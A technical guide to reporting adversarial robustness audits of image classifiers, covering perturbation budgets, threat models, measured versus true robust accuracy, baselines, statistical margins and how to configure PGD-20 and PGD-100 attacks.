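# Reporting standards for adversarial robustness audits: clean accuracy and PGD accuracy across epsilon budgets

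## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial robustness audit measures how often a classifier stays correct when an attacker may change each input by up to a stated amount. The classifiers here are image classifiers, which are programs, now mostly neural networks, that take in a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Ordinary testing counts a classifier's mistakes on unaltered pictures. An audit counts them again after someone has deliberately altered the pictures within the stated limit. The second count is harder to get right than it looks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon overturned the results of most papers proposing a defence, meaning a classifier built or modified to resist such changes.

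Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push a picture into a wrong class of their choosing, and found a hard-to-see change for every picture they tried. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced what became the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They worked out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny step in the harmful direction. The step was about the size of the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The network, GoogLeNet, then labelled the picture a gibbon, according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), though a person would still see the same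 panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues used linearity to explain why such small perturbations are enough. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Shifting every input by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, increases the sum by εmn. Because n can be in the thousands, the sum can change a lot even when ε is too small to see. The shifts add up only because they all move the sum in the same direction. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Whether linearity is the full explanation remains open, though an audit doesn't need to settle the question. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential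 misalignment*, still call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious and propose a geometric explanation instead, in which the images that a network confidently assigns to any one class spread through nearly every dimension of image space, so any image lies close to all the classes.

### Norms and budgets

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. To limit it, an auditor needs a measure of its size, and the two usual measures are norms:

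- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the list, ignoring its sign.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker may use. All the perturbations within that budget make up the ε-ball.

An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and audits usually divide these by 255 so they run from 0 to 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can move each colour value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every value at once, each in its own direction, provided the result is still a valid image.

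An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of a perturbation, which the attacker can distribute unevenly across the image. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 in every value, or a change of half the range in a single value. A perturbation that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 budget. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one norm does not establish robustness in the other.

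Two image datasets dominate the published evidence. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. In *RobustBench* (2021), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted the budgets that are now customary: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Such budgets are chosen because the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball, which is no longer true when the budget is large enough. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so an earlier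 report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 could not have been measuring robustness.

The scale used to state ε causes avoidable confusion. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, on the 0–255 scale. Several entries on the leaderboard used 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. Many networks also rescale pixel values before the first layer, and an ε stated on the rescaled values is a different budget. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids the problem by stating every budget in raw image space, before normalisation.

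### The threat model

A threat model, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A norm and an ε specify only the capabilities.

Image audits usually use untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The norm and the budget mainly define the attacker's capabilities. Papers also assume, often without saying so, that the attacker receives an image from the test set and edits its pixel values directly.

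An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the complete model and its parameters, to black-box access, which does not. Some black-box attackers can submit images and read the model's scores, some see only the final label, and some have a limited number of queries. Audits normally assume white-box access, including full knowledge of the defence. The assumption comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, since the design will probably leak. Another reason to assume white-box access is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness against the first implies robustness against the second, but not the reverse.

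A defender may still keep a small secret, similar to a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues ask that the secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet both requirements, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

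A robustness claim needs a threat model to make clear what would refute it. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Suppose a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5. Fooling it with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 reveals something useful about the defence but does not refute the claim, because such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm above 5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

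### True and measured robust accuracy

Take n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to x. True robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\right]$$

where δ ranges over the perturbations that leave a valid image. The bracketed term is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Its maximum over the ball is 1 as soon as one perturbation anywhere in the ball produces an error, so an image adds to R(ε) only if the classifier is right at every point of the ball. At ε = 0 the ball shrinks to the untouched image and R is simply clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right. A larger ε only adds points at which something can go wrong, which means that R can fall or stay level as ε grows, but never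 rise. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states part of this in terms of errors: robust error is never below ordinary error, and the two coincide at ε = 0.

The maximum loss over all allowed perturbations is hard to compute exactly. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits, far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time.

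So auditors run attacks. An attack is a search procedure which takes an image and returns one perturbation within the budget that it has found to be harmful, or has at least tried to make so. (The PGD attack, the usual choice, follows the slope of the model's error.) Let A be the set of attacks that the auditor ran, and δᵢᵃ the perturbation that attack a returned for image i. Measured robust accuracy is

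$$M_A(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i^{a})\neq y_i\right]$$

Only the maximum differs between the two formulas. In the first it runs over the whole ball, in the second over the few points of the ball that the attacks happened to return. The largest value among a few points cannot exceed the largest value over all of them, so the errors counted in M are at most the errors counted in R, and therefore

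$$R(\varepsilon) \le M_A(\varepsilon)$$

An attack can only reveal errors the classifier already has, and it may miss some, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. By convention, an image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack also counts as a failure, so measured robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right, and a first attack causes errors on 300 of those. Measured robust accuracy is then 60%. A second attack succeeds on 250 of the 900, but the first had already succeeded on 200 of them, so the second adds 50 new failures and the figure drops to 55%. A third attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The 55% is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which might be 54% or zero.

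The inequality holds only if every perturbation stays within the budget and the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. If a faulty attack exceeds the budget, the count will include errors that lie outside the ball. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard partly because the definition of robust accuracy changes for them.

This error differs from ordinary sampling error. A test-set estimate of ordinary loss is unbiased, so it may be too high or too low, and more test images bring it closer to the truth. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss measured under a particular attack is biased towards making the model look safe. Testing more images with the same attack does not reduce this bias, but a stronger attack does, and RobustBench lists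 cases where the reduction was large. One CIFAR-10 model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that serves as the common test, and 64.20% once someone added a further attack. Another went from 18.50% to 7.40%. Proofs can sometimes give a lower bound on the true figure. For one small verified network on the same list, the proven value is 32.24% and the measured value is 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

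On the leaderboard, a network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when they are clean and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. The top entry has accuracies of 93.68% and 73.71%. Most of the difference is due to adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed images that an attack keeps generating against its current parameters. Mądry and colleagues framed this as the min-max problem of choosing the parameters that minimize the loss when each training image carries the worst perturbation the budget allows.

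### What the norm-bounded model leaves out

Robustness within an ε-ball is different from robustness to natural corruptions such as blur and sensor noise. Benchmarks of natural corruption report average accuracy over corruption types and severities, with no adversary choosing the worst case. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a capable attacker searches for one directly.

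Robust accuracy also differs from security against real attackers, who have no reason to keep their changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) raises this objection. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, and viewers will accept the result. The norms also don't match what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that gains robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy is more exposed to this attack. In network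 intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients to evade detection.

Defenders of the norm-bounded threat model concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited", but hold that a model that fails against small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats robustness to bounded perturbations as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. How far it is necessary depends on the application. If the attacker can upload an image file, they can use any perturbation in the ball, so a failure in the audit is a failure in practice. If the attacker can only put stickers on a road sign that a passing camera will photograph,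 it is only a plausible judgement that a model that fails the audit will also fail in practice.

Under the narrow threat model, robustness is a question with a definite answer. Two classifiers audited at the same norm and ε can be compared, which vague assurances of security don't allow. Rando and colleagues think the field lost this clarity when it moved on to language models, though they consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved. A sceptic can also refute a reported figure by publishing the perturbed images, since anyone can then subtract the originals to check the budget and run the classifier to see whether the labels are wrong.

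## Clean accuracy, its baseline and its margin of error

Clean accuracy shows how much a defence reduces a model's performance when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very unlikely and an error under attack does little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

Clean and robust accuracy have to come from the same checkpoint (one saved copy of the network's parameters), because otherwise the two numbers describe different classifiers. Training produces many checkpoints, and the choice among them affects both numbers. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, measured robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images throughout training and kept the checkpoint that scored best.

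Preprocessing, meaning anything done to an image before it reaches the network, must match too. Croce and colleagues noticed that changing the versions of two software libraries changed the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. They suspected the cause was small differences in how the libraries resize images, and used fixed versions from then on.

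Because attacks are slow, the most tempting mismatch is to attack fewer test images than were used to measure clean accuracy. Running AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 model took Croce and colleagues almost 12 hours on a single GPU. For ImageNet, they attack a fixed 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images and publish the list. If an auditor attacks 1,000 images but reports clean accuracy on all 10,000, the difference between the two accuracies reflects both the attack and the chance selection of the 1,000 images.

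### Denominators

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and converting one into the other requires the denominator. Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 80%, and an attack succeeds on 40% of the images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is then 48%, not 60%. Out of 1,000 images, the classifier gets 800 right, the attack breaks 320 of those, and 480 remain. The 60% is the share of the 800 that survive, and it leaves out the 200 images that the classifier got wrong without any help. With clean accuracy C and success rate S on correctly classified images,

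$$\text{robust accuracy} = C\,(1-S)$$

The same 1,000 results also give a success rate of 32% if the auditor divides the 320 new errors by all the images, or 52% if every image that ends up misclassified counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly, and that some count any change of label as a success. Under that last rule, an attack succeeds even when it accidentally moves a misclassified image to its correct label.

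Attack success rates can also make a poor classifier look good. In the 2021 list from Croce and colleagues, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, while a small verified network had 44.73% and 32.64%. Attacks succeeded on 27.8% of the images the top model had classified correctly and 27.0% of those the small network had. The small network is slightly better by this measure, though it classifies only about half as many attacked images correctly.

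### Classifiers that may refuse to answer

Some defences compute a suspicion score for each image and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold. A defence that rejected every image would never mislabel an adversarial one, but it would be useless, so the report has to count the clean images that a defence rejects. If a defence rejects 100 of 1,000 clean images and labels 855 of the other 900 correctly, its accuracy is 95% on the images it accepts and 85.5% on all of them.

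Lowering a detector's threshold catches more adversarial images but also refuses more clean ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of adversarial images caught against the share of clean images wrongly refused, with one point for each threshold. The ranking of two detectors can change along the curve. Suppose detector A catches 90% of adversarial images and detector B catches 80% when each refuses 10% of clean images, but A catches 20% and B catches 50% when each refuses only 1%. Someone who saw only the first pair of figures would choose A, which would be a mistake for a service that can't refuse 10% of clean images. An attacker who knows the threshold will aim to stay below it, so the auditor also has to rerun the attack for each point.

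How serious a refusal is depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues mention settings where a system may refuse any very noisy image, and others where it may refuse adversarial images but must still classify ordinary noisy ones.

### The ordinary model as a baseline

A robust model with 84% clean accuracy may have lost two points or ten, depending on what an ordinary model would score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this gap for 186 robust models on four tracks of the RobustBench leaderboard. One track uses CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

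Bunzel subtracted several reference accuracies from each robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative gap means the robust model was less accurate. Two references are the best and median accuracies of ordinary models listed on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The others are the accuracy of the best ordinary model available by the year the robust model appeared and that of an ordinary model with the same architecture. Where Bunzel found no published figure for that architecture, a related architecture served as a proxy. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points.

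| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Best | Median | Best by that year | Same architecture, with proxies | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
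| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

Whether a robust model's clean accuracy looks high or low depends on the reference model. The leading ℓ2 model in the 2021 list from Croce and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.74%. That is 0.96 points above the ordinary network on the same list, 0.40 points above the WideResNet-40-8 that Bunzel uses as a proxy, and 3.76 points below the best ordinary model. None of these differences isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the robust model is larger than the first two networks and was trained on additional images, and nobody matched the best ordinary model to it in any way.

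Some of the CIFAR-100 proxies are wrong. The most robust model on that dataset is a WideResNet-70-16, a network about 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width. Its clean accuracy is 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. That is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), the source of that figure, gives no CIFAR-100 result for the WideResNet-40-8. Its WideResNet-28-10 reached 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.62 points. The largest same-architecture gap on the track, 34.48 points, is also exactly the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% scored by another WideResNet-70-16. The mean gap of −17.47 points is therefore too pessimistic. The −13.96 from exact matches is safer, though it comes from only ten models.

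On every track, the reference accuracy labelled "no extra data" equals the best accuracy without that filter. On ImageNet it is 91.00%, from CoCa, an image-text foundation model that nobody could train on ImageNet's labelled photographs alone. Bunzel acknowledges that the site's flag for extra data is imperfect. A gap to the best model therefore reflects differences in data and architecture as well as any accuracy lost by making a model robust. The paper's figure captions also need checking, because one puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, which is impossible if the mean is 87.49%.

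The study's most believable results are the exact matches on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and on ImageNet, where the average drop in clean accuracy is about eight points in both cases. But even the matched networks have different training recipes, which can also affect accuracy. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's results, the WideResNet-28-10 gained 1.25 points on CIFAR-100 with a different preprocessing scheme. The average also includes many older models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, only 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

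An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by training an ordinary network with the same architecture, data and preprocessing, and reporting its clean accuracy beside that of the defended network. Matched networks are feasible on a large scale. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) compared 71 public robust models with models of the same architectures trained without the robustness component.

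### Sampling error

The test images are a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a classifier is right on a share p of n independently drawn images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest at 50% accuracy, where it is about ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. At 94% accuracy, it is ±0.5 points for 10,000 images.

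The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack breaks all 1,000 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a classifier with 0.3% accuracy under that attack would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals handle such cases properly, and *ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on attacking deepfake detectors, uses both. Every method was run with three random seeds, but the intervals are based on a majority vote across the seeds for each of 713 images, because runs on the same image are not independent.

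Sampling error can raise or lower a measured accuracy, and it shrinks as more images are tested. An attack that misses adversarial examples makes robust accuracy look too high, and testing more images doesn't correct this. The error from a weak attack can be much larger than the sampling error. The CIFAR-10 model that lost 7.08 points when another attack was added to AutoAttack had a sampling margin of only about ±0.9 points. A stronger attack could therefore push robust accuracy below the lower end of its confidence interval. *ARMOR++* reports such a lower limit as "adversarial reliability", but it applies only to similar images under the same attack.

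When two models face the same images, their separate margins are a poor guide to the difference between them. Suppose model A withstands an attack on 520 of 1,000 images and model B on 490. Treating these as unrelated samples gives a difference of 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. But most images are easy for both models or hard for both, and those say nothing about which is better. If only A is right on 50 images and only B is right on 20, the 95% margin is

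$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

with b = 50, c = 20 and n = 1,000. The difference is now 3.0 ± 1.6 points. McNemar's test uses the same 70 disagreements and asks how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 50 to 20, which is less than once in 2,000 tries.

A paired comparison needs the result for every image, so readers cannot make one from a report that publishes only averages. *ARMOR++* does not treat a comparison as formally tested where per-image outcomes are missing. It also corrects for making 12 comparisons at once, since making more comparisons raises the probability that one will look significant by chance.

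### Variation between training runs

These margins apply to one trained network. A claim that one training method beats another covers all the networks each method might produce, which vary because training starts from random parameters and processes the images in random order. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds.

Clean and robust accuracy usually vary little between runs of standard adversarial training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports standard deviations of 0.08 points for clean accuracy and 0.18 points for robust accuracy under 100-step PGD across five runs on CIFAR-10. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also reports that both accuracies were fairly stable across five seeds.

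Small variation still matters when the claimed improvement is small. Zhong compared a new training method with an established one, TRADES, over three runs each, and describes the new method as significantly better in every setting. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.05% for the new method and 29.93% for TRADES, with standard deviations of about 0.15, so the gain is clear. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the new method reached 58.13% and TRADES 57.84%, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.19. With only three runs per method, a 95% interval for that difference is roughly 0.29 ± 0.36 points, so the true difference could be zero.

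Robustness can vary widely between training seeds even when clean accuracy barely changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to prove, for 100 images, that no perturbation within ε = 0.007 changed the label. They succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. They used the same images for every network, so the choice of images can't explain the spread.

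That result probably exaggerates what an ordinary audit would find. The networks had no adversarial training, and the verification program had five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. The budget is also in the range where the results change fastest. The proven share averaged 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference between networks becomes a large difference in the score. Still, none of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvements those papers claimed ranged from about 2 to 10 points.

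Repeating the attack on a fixed network usually changes the result much less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, and the largest standard deviation was 0.018 points. Randomised defences are an exception because the predicted label can change from one run to the next. For these defences, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs. When several kinds of variation matter, a bootstrap can combine them by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) does this for paired differences, resampling the experimental configurations, then the seeds, then the images.

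A developer who will use only one network can train ten from different seeds and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy, but then needs to measure that network on fresh images, because a seed that scores well on one set of images may not score well on another. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into two halves and comparing the networks' scores on each. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.966 on MNIST, but fell as low as 0.311 on photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost.

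## The PGD attack with 20 and with 100 steps

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on the panda image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that attack in smaller steps.

Both attacks need a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 99% and about 4.6 when p is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each value in the image, showing whether a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the loss. One pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network give the whole list. If L(x, y) is the loss on image x with correct label y, FGSM returns

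$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and then takes a single step of the full budget in that direction. This works well only if the slopes stay much the same out to the edge of the ε-ball. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.5% under PGD with 20 steps. They trained another network on FGSM images, and it scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Carlini and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a strong test of robustness.

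### The algorithm

PGD takes many short steps and measures the slopes again after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and k steps, it works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Draw each entry of the perturbation δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. **Signed step.** Add α to each entry of δ whose slope is positive, and subtract α where the slope is negative.
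4. **Projection.** Set any entry above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. **Clipping.** If a pixel value of x + δ has left the valid range from 0 to 1, move it to the nearer end of the range.
6. **Check.** Classify x + δ. If the label is wrong, keep this perturbation and stop.
7. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2 until k steps are complete.
8. **Restart.** If no perturbation has worked, begin again from a new random start, as often as the auditor allows.

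Take a red value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Suppose the random start puts it at 125. If its slope is positive, the first step moves it to 127, and the second would move it to 129, but projection brings it back to 128. It stays there until its slope changes sign, when it drops to 126. A value that began at 252 could rise only to 255, because clipping applies before the budget runs out. (The attack is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

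The signed step discards the size of each slope. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined why this works in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 for seven steps. With signed steps, 86.9% of the pixel values ended at the edge of the budget and accuracy fell to 43.19%. With raw gradients, only 59.1% of the values reached the edge, many others hardly moved, and accuracy was 44.54%. Their variant, which uses raw gradients but tracks how far each value would have gone without projection, lowered accuracy to 42.88%. The sign is therefore a convenient way to make every value move, but other update rules can do as well or better. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step, and projection shortens δ if it becomes longer than ε.

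*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard PGD functions in three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, did not check for success during the attack, as step 6 requires. Skipping the check wastes time, since most successful attacks need only a few steps. It can also distort the result. If an image is misclassified at step 12 but classified correctly again at step 20, an auditor who scores only the last perturbation will count it as robust.

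### What the name "PGD-20" leaves out

The habit of using 20 steps goes back to Mądry and colleagues. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with seven steps of size 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, then used 20 steps of the same size as their hardest test. Their larger network's accuracy was 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20. They stopped at 20 because other settings did not reduce accuracy significantly. The 2019 paper that introduced TRADES also tested with 20 steps at a budget of 0.031, but its step size was 0.003, less than half that of Mądry and colleagues.

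Both attacks are called "PGD-20", as is the one in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), which uses a step size of ε/4 and three random starts. At ε = 8/255, Durgule's step size would be 2/255, the same as Mądry and colleagues used, but at 16/255 it would be 4/255. The name specifies only the number of steps. The PGD function in *Torchattacks*, a PyTorch library of attacks, also needs a budget, a step size and a choice of whether to start at random. Those settings still don't specify the loss, the number of restarts, the scoring of intermediate perturbations, or whether the attack is targeted.

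### How far the steps can reach

A pixel value can move by at most kα in k steps of size α, so 20 steps of 2/255 can move it by at most 40/255. This is more than enough for a budget of 8/255, where a value needs four steps to go from the original image to the edge of the budget and eight to cross from one edge to the other. It is too little for a budget of 64/255, because an attack that starts from the original image cannot change any value by more than 40/255. With 100 steps the limit is 200/255, which is more than the full width of 128/255.

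A random start only partly makes up for the short reach of 20 steps. At 64/255, each value starts somewhere in a range 128/255 wide, and 20 steps can move it at most 40/255. Only about 31% of values start close enough to reach the edge they are heading for. The other 69% fall short even if their gradients never change sign. If accuracy drops between PGD-20 and PGD-100 at this budget, the drop probably reflects the step size more than the model.

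The remedy is to make the step size proportional to ε. To see why, measure each perturbation as a fraction of the budget, u = δ/ε, so that every entry of u lies between −1 and 1 whatever ε is. Dividing the signed step by ε gives

$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(u + \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where g is the gradient, whose signs the rescaling does not affect. The step size now appears only in the ratio α/ε. If the auditor holds α constant while raising ε, this ratio shrinks and the attack explores a smaller and smaller part of the ball. If the auditor sets α to a fixed fraction of ε, the attack can cover the same part of the ball at every budget. Crossing the full width takes 2ε/α steps, so k steps are enough only if

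$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\varepsilon}{k}$$

With 20 steps, PGD needs a step size of at least ε/10 to cross the ε-ball from one side to the other. At ε/10, the crossing uses all 20 steps and leaves none for changing direction. A step size of ε/4 crosses in eight steps and leaves twelve.

A fixed step size can also be too large for very small budgets. If ε is 1/255 and α is 2/255, every step moves each value to an edge of its allowed range, so the attack never tries values in between. Making the step size proportional to ε prevents this too, but doesn't guarantee convergence. The loss may be more irregular in a larger ball, and the attack may then need more steps as well as longer ones.

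In ℓ2, the steps can partly cancel because each may point in a new direction. If the directions were unrelated, as in a random walk, k steps of length α would move the perturbation only about α√k from its start, so reaching the edge of the budget would require α to be about ε/√k. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this is 0.11 with 20 steps and 0.05 with 100. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses a random-walk argument to set its step sizes, after some standard choices had left the perturbations well inside the intended budget.

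No single step size, as a fraction of ε, is best for every model. Croce and Hein (2020) warn in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that PGD's step size may need careful adjustment for each new network. Yang and colleagues tried seven values from 0.2ε to 2ε on every model and kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy. This search is legitimate because any successful perturbation within the budget exposes a real classifier error, however the auditor found it.

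### Reading the two results together

If PGD-20 and PGD-100 use the same random starts and step size, and the classifier is deterministic, the first 20 steps of PGD-100 are identical to PGD-20. If the auditor also keeps every successful perturbation, PGD-100 must break every image that PGD-20 breaks, so accuracy under PGD-100 can't be higher than under PGD-20.

A large drop in accuracy from PGD-20 to PGD-100 means that PGD-20 had not converged. The PGD-20 accuracy is still a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, but a loose one, and PGD-100 may not have converged either. If accuracy drops from 52% to 43%, running more steps is more sensible than publishing 43% as the final result.

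Equal accuracy under PGD-20 and PGD-100 shows only that this search has stopped improving. Another starting point, step size or loss might still break more images, and on some defences the two accuracies are close but both far too high. Even 1,000 steps may leave a gap between PGD accuracy and the accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, which comes from a suite of several attacks. Doldo and colleagues came within 7 percentage points of the leaderboard on four CIFAR-100 models, and within 1 point on four of five ImageNet models.

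If accuracy rises with more steps, something is wrong with the attack or the comparison. The auditor may have scored only the last perturbation, or derived the step size from the number of steps, so that the longer attack took a different path. The model may be random, perhaps because somebody left on a component meant only for training. Fresh random starts can also produce a small rise by chance. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that an iterative attack that does worse than FGSM, which takes a single step, is often incorrect. They suggest plotting the loss for a single image during the attack, and trying a smaller step size if the loss doesn't move steadily in the attacker's favour.

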